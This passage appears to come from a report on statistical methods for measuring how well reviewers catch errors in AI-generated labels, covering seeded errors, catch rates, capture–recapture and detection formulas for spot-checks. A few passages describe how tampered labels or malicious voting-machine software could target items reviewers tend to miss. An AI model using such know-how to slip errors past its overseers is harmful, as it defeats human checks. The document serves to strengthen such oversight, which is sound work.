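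These differences also make the simple interval too narrow, because 40 results from one person are not 40 independent observations of reviewers in general. Anglin handles the same problem in texts that share an author with the design effect, a figure from survey research approximately equal to 1 + ρ(B − 1). For seeds, B would be the number per reviewer and ρ the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. For the divided team, ρ is about 0.6. If each of the six people saw 40 seeds, the design effect would be about 24, and the 240 results would be equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. With 60 such reviewers and four seeds each, 240 results would be equivalent to about 86 independent ones.

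This penalty applies when the rate has to hold for reviewers nobody has tested. If the same six people will do all the checking, it is better to give each of them 40 seeds and find out which two miss most of the errors. The number of distinct seeds matters in a similar way, because showing the same six wrong labels to 40 people reveals a lot about those six labels and little about other errors.

Most programmes will have only a few seeds per person, so a reviewer's own score is a very imprecise estimate of their catch rate. Someone who catches four out of four has an exact interval of 40% to 100%. A beta-binomial model improves the estimate by also using the rest of the team's results. It assumes that reviewers' true catch rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, and whose average is a/(a + b). Given a reviewer's true rate, the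 number of seeds they catch follows a binomial distribution. The analyst fits a and b to everyone's results and then estimates each person's rate as (a + seeds caught)/(a + b + seeds shown). This is equivalent to adding a + b imaginary seeds, caught at the team's average rate, to each reviewer's results.

Suppose the fit gives a = 7 and b = 3. A reviewer who catches one seed out of four gets an estimate of 8/14, or 57%, because four seeds are weak evidence against a team average of 70%. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 40 has the same raw score of 25% but gets an estimate of 17/50, or 34%. In the divided team, the reviewers differ so much that a + b would be only about 0.7, and the estimate for one out of four would be 32%. The estimate therefore borrows more from the team average when the reviewers are more alike. A single beta curve is a crude description of two distinct groups, though,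 and a model that treats them separately might suit the divided team better.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a model of this kind on simulated benchmark results, with clusters of related questions in place of reviewers. Of the methods they compared, only the Bayesian version of the clustered model gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative. Anglin has since found that the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals also work if the analyst reduces the sample size used in the formula to allow for the clustering and the small number of people. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the adjusted Agresti–Coull interval contained the true value 94.7% of the time.

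### Rates for each type of error

Catch rates also need to be separated by error type, because the pooled rate depends on an arbitrary choice of which errors to seed. The emissions workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and 31% of broken rules, so a test with equal numbers of each would give a pooled rate of 56.5%. If nine in ten of the AI's own errors broke the rules, the workers would catch about 36% of its errors overall. Reporting the rate for each type lets readers reweight the figures as they learn what errors the labeler makes. A hierarchical model with terms for both the reviewer and the error type can also provide these separate rates.

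Estimating a separate catch rate for each type of error takes many more seeds. If 100 seeds are split equally among four types, each type gets 25, and if reviewers catch 18 of those, the interval for that type's catch rate is 51% to 88%. By Anglin's figures, measuring a rate near 70% to within 10 points takes 78 seeds, so four types need about 312, before any allowance for differences between reviewers.

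Research on crowdsourcing recommends far fewer control questions, but its aim is to reduce the error in workers' pooled answers. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, considered workers who estimate numbers, such as the prices of household goods. More control questions give a better measure of each worker's bias but leave less time for questions with unknown answers. In their simplest model, a worker answers ℓ questions, of which q are controls, and the error in the pooled answers is proportional to (1 + 1/q)/(ℓ − q). This error is smallest when q is close to √ℓ, which Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) restate as a rule of thumb in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*.

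A worker with 400 questions would therefore get about 20 controls. That may be enough to correct the worker's bias when combining answers, but the rule is a poor guide for estimating the catch rate itself. With 20 seeds, an estimated rate of 70% would have an interval from 46% to 88%.

The same paper found that workers need even fewer controls if the analyst also scores them by their agreement with one another. But when the analyst's model left out a bias that the simulated workers had, this method needed controls for almost half the questions and did worse than the simpler one. It looks particularly risky for accept-or-reject review, because reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly.

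### Estimating the errors that remain

Mills's estimate of the bugs left in a program also works for wrong labels. If the material contained N natural errors and reviewers catch them at the same rate s as the seeds, they will find k = sN on average. The estimated total is therefore k/s, of which k(1 − s)/s remain. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeds and also find 14 natural errors, there were probably about 20 natural errors, and about six remain. The interval for s puts the total between about 17 and 26, so three to 12 might remain. Chance variation in the number of natural errors found adds further uncertainty.

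Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, traces the software version to a technical report that Mills wrote in 1972. Strayhorn described the equivalent procedure for data sets in 1990 as the "known errors method". Both versions assume that seeds and natural errors are equally easy to find, and the estimate can be far off if they aren't. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeds but only 40% of the natural errors, and find 14 natural errors, the formula gives three or four remaining errors when the true number is 21. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, with one planted error in each version, and found that some seeds are easier to find than others.

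The count k must include only confirmed errors, so someone has to adjudicate the rejections first. If a sample of 300 labels contains three natural errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct labels will reject, on average, about two wrong labels and six correct ones. Counting all eight as natural errors would lead to an estimate of more than 11 errors in the sample. Subtracting the expected number of false rejections is possible in principle, but when errors are this rare, a small mistake in the false rejection rate would make the estimate far too high or too low.

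If reviewers find no natural errors, k/s is zero whether they caught 95% of the seeds or 20%. Pfleeger gives a separate formula for testers who continue until they have found all S seeds and find no natural errors. The confidence that the program has no natural errors is then S/(S + 1), so 10 seeds give 91% and 49 seeds give 98%.

Pfleeger calls this figure the probability that the program has no faults, which seems too strong. If there were exactly one natural fault, as easy to find as the ten seeds, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of turning up after all of them, so the testers would have had a 91% chance of finding it by the time they found the last seed. The probability that no fault exists also depends on how likely one was before testing. The formula suits label review badly because a reviewer normally sees each label once and does not keep searching until every seed is found.

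### Two reviews and no seeds

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In label review, two people check the same labels separately, and the errors the first one finds serve as seeds for the second. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the second has caught m/n₁ of the first one's errors. Dividing n₂ by that rate gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total number of errors, n₁n₂/m.

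In Pfleeger's example, one group of software testers finds 25 faults and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The estimated catch rates are 50% and 60%, and the estimated total is 50 faults. Together the groups have found 40 different faults, so about 10 remain.

When the overlap is small, a change of one shared error moves the estimate a lot. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, gives an example in which two programmers find 20 and 25 errors. An overlap of four, five or six implies a total of 125, 100 or 83. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated six estimators and preferred Chapman's version, which still gives an answer when the overlap is zero: (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. A spot-check of 300 labels with three errors would contain too few errors for any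 of these formulas to give a reliable estimate. With seeding, the organiser can plant as many errors as the measurement needs.

Capture–recapture uses only natural errors, so it doesn't depend on planted errors resembling them. It does assume that the two reviewers' misses are independent, so that an error one reviewer missed is no harder for the other to find. If 100 labels are wrong, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, then on average each finds 50 errors, 41 of which both find. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 61. Together the reviewers have found 59 different errors, so they would conclude that only two remain, when 41 do.

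Some estimators allow for some errors being harder to find than others. R-bloggers' *Right or Wrong?* describes two statisticians who check the same report and find 15 and 18 errors, with six in common. Lincoln–Petersen estimates a total of 45 errors (95% interval 32 to 72), while Anne Chao's estimator gives 64 (39 to 139). Chao's formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of different errors found, where f₁ is the number that only one person found and f₂ is the number that both found. For the 100 wrong labels above, it raises the estimate only from 61 to 63, because errors that almost nobody finds barely affect the counts.

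The estimate can also be too high. The 1977 report notes that two programmers with different techniques may be "fishing in different waters", which makes the overlap too small. Reviewers of AI labels are more likely to share blind spots, since they usually see the same label, explanation and guidelines. Seeds of the hard type would reveal such a blind spot if the person planting them knew that this type of error existed.

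False rejections cause more trouble here than with seeds. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, used related estimators to study crowds of workers who clean data. These estimators treat rarely reported errors as evidence of many more that nobody has reported, and a correct record flagged by one careless worker looks like a rarely reported error. To make the estimate more stable, they counted how often the majority verdict on a record changed as more workers voted.

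With only two reviewers, a majority vote can't settle which rejections are correct, and wrong rejections can greatly inflate the estimated number of errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct labels. On average, each reviewer rejects about 27 labels, and both reject about five of the same ones. Applying the Lincoln–Petersen estimator to these raw rejections would give an estimate of about 136 wrong labels instead of 10.

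## How much should the miss rate lower the detection chance claimed for a spot-check?

The claimed chance of exposing a batch in which 1% of labels are wrong by checking 300 labels is 95%. It falls to 78% if reviewers reject only half of the wrong labels they see, and to 61% if they reject 31%, the rate at which the emissions workers caught broken rules.

### The discounted formula

A randomly drawn label is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer rejects a wrong label with probability s, so the chance of catching an error on each draw is ps. If the draws and the reviewer's decisions are independent, the chance of catching no errors in n labels is (1 − ps)^n. The detection probability, discounted for missed errors, is therefore 1 − (1 − ps)^n.

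With p = 1% and s = 50%, ps is 0.5%. The chance of catching no errors is 0.995^300, or 22.2%, which leaves a 77.8% chance of detection. A perfect reviewer would have the same chance with a batch containing half as many errors. Most of the loss comes from samples with few errors. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has a 97% chance of catching at least one if the sample contains five, but only a 50% chance if it contains one.

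| Catch rate | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Highest plausible error rate after 300 checks with no errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.1% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 82% | 91.5% | 364 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 87.8% | 427 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 31% | 60.6% | 965 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 2,995 | 9.9% |

The first two columns of figures assume that 1% of labels are wrong. The number of checks needed is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ps), or roughly 3/(ps), so it grows in proportion to 1/s. A developer who learns that reviewers catch only half of all errors can keep the original 95% claim by doubling the sample.

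Plant inspectors already work this way. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) sets standards for checking traded plants for pests, and its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) gives the same formula, with "efficacy of detection" in place of the catch rate. It advises inspectors not to assume 100% efficacy, because some pests are hard to see, some infected plants have no symptoms, and people make mistakes. Its table for a 1% infestation also gives 299 checks at full efficacy and 598 at 50%.

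The formula suits large, well-mixed batches. When the sample is more than about 5% of the batch, each draw noticeably changes what is left, so fewer checks are needed. For a consignment of 1,000 units, the IPPC tables give 258 checks at full efficacy and 450 at 50%. More checks are needed when errors are clustered and inspectors sample whole boxes. The same problem would arise if reviewers checked 300 AI labels as six pages of 50 on similar prompts. Most of the errors might be on a few pages that nobody drew, so it is safer to draw the 300 labels individually.

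Factories faced this problem earlier in acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects n items from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than a set number are defective. The plan's operating characteristic curve shows the chance of acceptance for each true defect rate. Early plans assumed that inspectors made no mistakes. Minton examined verification errors in plans for processing survey data in 1972, and Collins, Case and Bennett studied inspection error in single sampling plans in 1973. Dorris and Foote published a survey of work on inspection error in 1978. The basic correction replaces the true defect rate, p, with the apparent rate, ps + (1 − p)f, where s is the chance that an inspector catches a defect and f is the false rejection rate.

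According to *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*, simple methods existed for redesigning a plan to have the intended curve despite inspector error. But these methods usually assumed that the inspector's error rates were constant, while many studies had found that they change with the quality and complexity of the incoming items. A catch rate measured on a batch with many errors may therefore be wrong to use in the formula for a batch with very few.

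### What a check with no rejections can prove

Suppose reviewers check n = 300 labels and reject none. If p is the error rate and s is the share of errors that reviewers catch, solving (1 − ps)^n = 0.05 for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/(ns), which is the rule of three divided by the catch rate. For a batch of 100,000 labels, that bound is about 1,000 wrong labels if reviewers catch every error, 2,000 if they catch half, and 3,200 if they catch 31%.

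Veterinary services use this reasoning to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. Testing a sample can't prove that no animal is infected, so the organisers assume a low infection rate, called the "design prevalence", and calculate the chance that the survey would have found the infection at that rate. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first sample sizes for these surveys assumed a perfect test, and how later methods allowed for imperfect tests and for the clustering of infected animals on certain farms.

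*Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology* describes a Minnesota study of Johne's disease, an intestinal infection of cattle. The test had a sensitivity of only 52%, and the researchers calculated how many cows each herd would have to test. If a herd's results were all negative but it had tested too few cows, they left it out of the analysis instead of counting it as negative. A developer could treat a spot-check the same way. If the standard is 95% confidence of exposing a 1% error rate and reviewers catch 31% of errors, the check requires 965 labels, so it is still unfinished after 300 labels without a rejection.

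The choice of s can matter a lot even when someone has measured it. For lumpy skin disease, another cattle infection, *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives a test sensitivity of 83% in experiments, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75% to 80% in later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia. The report uses 80%, which gives a sample of 106 herds for a design prevalence of 3.5%. At 59%, the same calculation gives 144 herds.

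A detection probability also differs from the probability that the batch is good. Meletis and colleagues distinguish the chance that a survey finds an infection that is present from the chance that the infection is absent when the survey finds nothing. The second figure depends on how likely the infection was before the survey. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a labeler gets 1% of its labels wrong and a 90% chance that it makes no errors. After 300 checks find no errors, the chance that the labeler is faulty falls to 0.5% if reviewers catch every error, but only to 2.4% if they catch half and 4.2% if they catch 31%.

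### False rejections and the alarm threshold

These calculations assume that a rejection means the label was wrong. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct labels, a sample of 300 from a flawless labeler will produce six rejections on average and at least one 99.8% of the time. A rule that flags a batch at the first rejection would therefore flag almost every batch, even those with no wrong labels.

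One solution is to raise the threshold. To keep false alarms below 5%, the developer would have to require at least 11 rejections out of 300, a number reviewers would reach about 4% of the time even if every label were correct. But this makes real errors much harder to detect. If 1% of labels are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they would reject about eight labels on average, and the chance of reaching 11 is 19%.

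The other solution is for someone to examine every rejection and raise an alarm only when the label was wrong. If this adjudicator makes no mistakes, the threshold can stay at one confirmed error, and the chance of detection returns to 88%. Veterinary surveys also usually assume no false positives, because officials follow up each positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Meletis and colleagues caution that this assumption may fail where a disease is common or nobody does confirmatory tests. A spot-check without adjudication loses most of its statistical power, and adjudicating eight rejections is little work compared with reviewing 300 labels.

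Where confirmation is impractical, the threshold, meaning the number of positives needed to fail a sample, has to rise with the size of the sample. In a Brazilian survey of bovine tuberculosis, the skin test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, so it gave a false positive for one healthy animal in 200. *Epidemiological situation of bovine and bubaline tuberculosis in the state of Pará* reports that one positive animal was enough to classify a herd of up to 99 cows as infected, but that herds of 100 or more, where the researchers tested 40 animals, needed two. When 40 animals are tested, about 18% of healthy herds would have failed with a threshold of one, compared with under 2% with a threshold of two.

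### Estimating the error rate from the rejections

A developer may also want to know the share of labels that are wrong, p. The share that reviewers reject, q, includes both caught errors and false rejections: q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f)/(s − f). Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests.

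Suppose reviewers reject 50 of 1,000 labels, or 5%. Their catch rate, measured on seeded errors, is 70%, and their false rejection rate, measured on clean controls, is 2%. The estimated share of wrong labels is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or 4.4%. This is below the raw 5% because false rejections add slightly more to the count than misses take away. At a catch rate of 50%, the estimate would be 6.3%. If an adjudicator has removed the false rejections, f is zero and the formula becomes q/s, which is Mills's estimate of the total number of bugs, expressed as a rate.

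The precision of the estimate depends on how precisely the two rates that go into it are known. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula with a separate term for each source of uncertainty. If the catch rate in the example came from 40 seeds and the false rejection rate from 100 clean controls, the 95% interval for the share of wrong labels runs from about zero to 8.8%. Treating both rates as exactly known would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 2.4% to 6.4%. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the false rejection rate and about 4% from the catch rate. With 1,000 clean controls, the interval would shrink to between 1.9% and 6.9%. When most labels are right, the controls therefore limit the precision of this estimate more than the seeds do, although the seeds matter more for the detection probability.

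The same thing happened in Edwards and colleagues' own example. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

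The estimator can also give impossible answers. If reviewers reject only five of 300 labels when their false rejection rate is 2%, the estimated share of wrong labels is −0.5%. With 1% of labels wrong and a catch rate of 70%, chance would produce a negative estimate nearly one time in five. A negative estimate may also mean that the false rejection rate was lower in the real work than in the test. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises the estimator for producing negative estimates and for the common practice of treating the test's error rates as certain. Even the interval that Rogan and Gladen designed to include this uncertainty performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Edwards and colleagues describe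 one alternative, the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the survey and the validation data. Another alternative is a Bayesian model, which can rule out negative rates from the start.

No correction helps if a reviewer rejects wrong labels and right labels at the same rate (s = f). A reviewer who rejects 5% of each will reject 5% of any batch, so the number of errors can't be estimated from the number of rejections.

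### Voters who did not check their ballots

Elections provide an unusually direct test of how misses and false alarms combine. A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen machine that records a voter's choices and prints a paper ballot for the voter to scan. Malicious software could print a different choice from the voter's. Auditing the paper afterwards would not reveal this, because the paper itself would be wrong. The safeguard is that voters can read their ballots before scanning them.

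In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues measured how well this works. They set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines they had modified and 13 races from the city's recent midterm ballot. They told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new type of voting machine. The machines changed one race on every printed ballot.

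Of the 91 people who voted without special prompting, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and six (6.6%) told a poll worker that something was wrong. The researchers then tried several ways to get people to check the printout.

| What the researchers added | Participants | Reported the error to a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
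| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 6.7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| After printing, the question "Have you carefully reviewed each selection on your printed ballot?" | 31 | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder about the official record | 13 | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question about reviewing | 21 | 85.7% |

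Only the last result was a statistically significant improvement in reporting, and with 21 people its exact interval runs from 64% to 97%. The participants in that group had a written list to compare with the printout, which made the task more like checking a figure against a table. The lists were random, though, so the voters may have been checking whether they had followed instructions. A mock election may also matter less to people than a real one, and the participants were better educated than American voters overall. Some of those who noticed the wrong choice thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

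Bernhard and colleagues then calculated how many complaints an attack would cause. If 100,000 people vote and the margin of victory is 0.5%, or 500 votes, moving 250 votes from the winner to the loser erases the margin. If voters notice and correct a share d of the misprinted ballots, the attacker has to misprint 250/(1 − d) of them. When d is 6.6%, the attacker has to misprint 268 ballots, and 18 of the 100,000 voters complain. In general, with a margin of m, the share of voters who complain is md/(2(1 − d)).

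Each correction adds to the evidence and forces the attacker to alter another ballot, so complaints rise faster than the catch rate. If voters caught 86% of the misprints, the attacker would have to misprint about 1,800 ballots, which would cause more than 1,500 complaints.

By the discounted formula, at least one of the 268 voters with a misprinted ballot would almost certainly complain. But some voters always complain by mistake, and officials can't prove whether the voter or the machine was wrong, so one complaint is not enough to trigger an investigation. If officials investigate when 0.1% of voters complain, voters have to catch 29% of misprints for this attack to trigger one. If officials rerun the election only when 1% complain, voters have to catch 80%. The adjudicator of a spot-check has an easier job, because they can still examine the prompt and both answers.

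Using the machines less would also help. In Maryland, most people mark their ballots by hand and only 1.8% of voters use the machines, so an attacker would have to alter a much larger share of the machine-printed ballots to change the result. A catch rate of 6.7% would then be enough for 1% of machine users to complain.

The model is optimistic because it assumes the attacker picks ballots at random. Malware could target voters who skipped races, voted for candidates from different parties, or used large text or audio, since they may be less likely to notice a change. The average catch rate would then overstate detection on the targeted ballots, just as it would for wrong labels chosen because reviewers tend to miss them.

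### Carrying the uncertainty in the catch rate through

If reviewers reject 28 of 40 seeds, their measured catch rate is 70%, with an interval from 53.5% to 83.4%. With 300 checks and an error prevalence of 1%, the measured rate gives a detection probability of 88%, and the ends of the interval give 80% and 92%.

A cautious developer would use the lower end and claim an 80% chance of detection. Raising that chance back to 95% would take 559 checks, compared with 427 at the measured catch rate of 70%. Testing more seeds can reduce the review work needed later. If reviewers caught 280 of 400 seeds, the lower end would be about 65%, and roughly 460 checks would be enough.

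The other method is to average the detection probability over the plausible values of s. With a uniform prior, 28 catches out of 40 give a beta distribution for s with a mean of 69%, and the averaged detection probability is 87%. This is a reasonable forecast of how often such a check would succeed, but it is less suitable for a safety claim because the possibility that reviewers are very good offsets the possibility that they are poor.

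### Uneven catch rates

An average catch rate is more misleading when reviewers' catch rates really differ. In the earlier team of six, four reviewers catch 95% of errors and two catch 20%, for an average of 70%. The team's chance of detecting a 1% error rate with 300 checks depends on how it divides the work.

| Who checks the 300 labels | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| All six reviewers, 50 randomly assigned labels each | 88% |
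| One reviewer, chosen at random from the six | 78% |
| One of the four strong reviewers | 94% |
| One of the two weak reviewers | 45% |

The average rate of 70% gives the right answer only when the team shares the sample. When one person checks everything, a strong reviewer raises the chance of detection from 88% to about 94%, but a weak one lowers it to about 45%. Strong reviewers can't offset that loss because they can add at most 12 points. Splitting every sample among several reviewers avoids the loss and requires no extra checks.

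A developer has less control over the types of error. The emissions workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and 31% of broken rules. These rates average 56.5%, which gives 300 checks an 82% chance of exposing a 1% error rate if half the errors are of each type. But a faulty labeler may keep making the same mistake, and then the chance is 92% if it misspells figures and 61% if it breaks rules. If the two kinds of labeler are equally likely, the average chance is 76%. A developer who doesn't know which errors to expect should base any guarantee on the lowest catch rate.

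If reviewers never catch one type of error and a labeler makes only that type, s is zero and the detection chance, 1 − (1 − ps)^n, is zero for every n. Reviewers could read all 100,000 labels without exposing the labeler. A pooled catch rate would hide this. Suppose half the seeds are of a type that reviewers catch 90% of the time and half are of a type they never catch. The pooled rate is 45%, and a check of 3,000 labels would appear to have a better than 99.99% chance of detection.

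A batch with both types of error would fail that check, but only because of the visible errors. The developer might retrain the labeler until those disappeared, and the next batch would pass with the invisible errors still in it. An article on cancer screening from Queen Mary University of London describes a similar problem with headline figures. A test that finds 70% of bladder cancers sounds better than one that finds 50% of bladder and kidney cancers combined if the report omits that the first test finds no kidney cancers.

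### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch a share s of errors and miss errors independently, both miss an error with probability (1 − s)². The pair's catch rate is 1 − (1 − s)², which is 75% when each reviewer catches half. For the usual 300 labels, adding the second reviewer raises the chance of detection from 78% to 90%.

The second reviewer could instead check 300 new labels, which would raise the detection chance to 95%. Under these assumptions, checking new labels is always the better use of the time, because two reviewers checking the same labels have a combined catch rate of 2s − s², which is less than twice one reviewer's rate, s. Having two people check the same labels makes sense mainly when the batch is small or when the second person might catch errors the first never would.

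That second reason no longer holds if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors. In the earlier capture–recapture example, where half the errors were easy and half were hard, each reviewer caught 50% of errors but together they caught only 59%, so the chance of detection with 300 labels is 83%. If no reviewer caught the hard half, a second reviewer with the same training would not help with those errors. A reviewer with different expertise might, and seeding hard errors would show whether they did.

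A second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict is even less likely to judge independently, as the Swedish census checkers showed. Two reviewers also produce almost twice as many false rejections as one, and someone has to adjudicate them all.

### Audits that take the reviewer's verdict as the truth

Recent methods for auditing labels focus far more on sampling than on the reviewer's mistakes. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed ATLAS, which chooses the labels an expert should check next and gives a confidence interval that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. They tested it on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners may be paid according to the species their cameras record. Estimating the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points took a median of 603 expert reviews, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with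 the same kind of guarantee.

The guarantee treats the expert's label as the truth, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If 10% of the labels were wrong and experts accepted half of those, more reviews would narrow the interval around 5% instead of 10%. Dividing by a measured catch rate would correct the centre of the interval, but the interval would also have to widen to allow for the uncertainty in that rate.

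*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model missed 55% of the remote postings but rarely marked an on-site job as remote. The usual check looks only at postings the model marked as remote, so the model would have passed. The remote jobs it missed paid more than the ones it found, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small.

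To correct this, Farahat had two readers examine a sample of marked and unmarked postings, following a written rule and without seeing the salaries. Hiding the salaries may well have mattered. When a person could see the pay, their decisions about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply, although Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive.

The correction still assumes that the posting contains enough information to determine the right label, and that the readers have found that label once they settle their disagreements. One of the two readers can be a language model, which might miss some of the same things as the labeler. Mistakes have an especially large effect among the unmarked postings, where one reading can represent 300 records. If both readers overlook the same remote job there, the audit undercounts the model's misses by about 300.

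## Do planted errors stand in for the errors that matter?

Applying a catch rate measured on seeded errors to the labeler's real errors takes a short argument:

1. Reviewers reject a share s of the seeded errors.
2. The wrong labels that matter are, on average, as hard to catch as the seeded ones.
3. So reviewers reject a share s of the wrong labels that matter.

Using more seeds makes the first premise more precise but doesn't support the second. The second premise requires planted errors to be as hard to catch as real ones, even if they don't look like them. It can hold for one threat and fail for another, since seeds that match the labeler's ordinary mistakes may be much easier to catch than labels someone has tampered with.

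### How the mix of errors changes the rate

In the accuracy classification task described earlier, nearly nine in ten of the language models' errors were on ambiguous items, although the models' error rates imply that only about a tenth of all items were ambiguous. If a developer planted errors by swapping labels on randomly chosen items from such a set, most of the planted errors would therefore be easy to catch, while most of the labeler's own errors would be hard to catch.

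Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong labels on clear items and 30% on ambiguous ones. The last column assumes, as before, that 1% of labels are wrong and reviewers check 300 labels.

| | On clear items | On ambiguous items | Catch rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, swapped at random | 90% | 10% | 84% | 92% |
| Natural errors | 10% | 90% | 36% | 66% |

The test would give a catch rate of 84% even though reviewers catch only 36% of the labeler's actual errors, and a larger test would only make the 84% look more certain.

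A developer who has recorded each seed's type can reweight the results to match the natural mix of errors, but first has to find out what that mix is. The natural errors that reviewers have already caught are a poor guide because they include too many easy ones. In this example, reviewers would catch nine easy errors and 27 hard ones out of 100 natural errors. Easy errors would make up a quarter of the caught errors but only a tenth of all errors, so weighting by the caught errors would give a catch rate of 45% instead of the correct 36%.

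*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) addresses a similar problem with AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. It suggests dividing the number of caught errors of each type by the catch rate for that type. Nine easy errors caught at a 90% rate imply a total of 10, and 27 hard errors caught at a 30% rate imply a total of 90, which recovers the true mix of easy and hard errors.

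The correction is imprecise for hard errors, where it matters most. If the 30% catch rate came from 12 catches out of 40 hard seeds, its interval runs from 17% to 47%, so the 27 hard errors caught could represent a total of 58 to 163. Litvak points out that the correction also fails for types of error that no reviewer catches, because there are no caught errors to divide by the catch rate. And it assumes that hard seeds are as difficult to catch as natural errors of the same type, so it still depends on the second premise, but within each type.

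### Artificial faults in software

Software researchers have studied for decades whether artificial faults behave like real ones, because real faults are scarce and hard to collect. Many artificial faults are mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change made by rule, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. So poorly chosen planted errors can make the measured catch rate too low as well as too high.

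Later work mostly supports the use of mutants. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites three studies, including one at Google, that found that tests able to detect mutants also tend to detect real faults. One of the three, by Just and colleagues, found that 73% of real faults were "coupled" to mutants, which means roughly that tests that expose the mutant also expose the fault (cited in *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, 2020). One possible reason the other 27% were not coupled is that most real faults involve more than two places in the code, while an ordinary mutant changes only one.

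Coupling is also a weaker property than seeding requires. Tests that catch more mutants may also catch more real faults, but a set of tests could still catch 95% of the mutants and only 50% of the faults. That would be good enough for deciding which of two reviewers is better, but not for the detection formula, which requires the actual value of s.

Ahmed and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial faults in neural networks with real faults from four public collections of bugs. They put one kind into the training data or training code before training a network, and the other directly into a finished network. The first kind behaved more like the real faults, but it is far slower to produce because each fault requires training the network again. Earlier studies cited in the paper found the second method about 61 and 150 times faster. Artificial faults seem to be more realistic when they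 enter at the same stage as real ones. For labels, that would mean letting an AI labeler make the mistake itself instead of editing its finished work.

All these studies used automated tests, which run the program, whereas a reviewer reads it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) comes closer to human review by having 12 language models review hardware design code without running it. For 42 of the designs, there was both a mutant and a real bug made by an AI code generator. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the mutant 9 times. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutant changes a single visible token, while an AI-written bug is part of code that was generated to look right.

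The catch rates, 94% for real bugs and 98% for mutants, are both so high that the difference would hardly affect a spot-check's chance of detection. But the miss rate was three times as high for real bugs, so using the mutants to estimate how many real bugs remained would have given about a third of the true number. The 504 decisions for each kind of bug came from only 42 bugs, each shown to 12 models, so a few unusually hard bugs could explain much of the gap.

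### Errors planted in scientific papers

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how many planted errors AI reviewers found in scientific papers. They did not test people, so we can infer little about human reviewers from their catch rates, but they show how much the rate depends on the person writing the errors.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, working from a list of 62 categories. The first set was "too basic", and the models found the errors so easily that the test was useless. Litvak revised the set several times and found that better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

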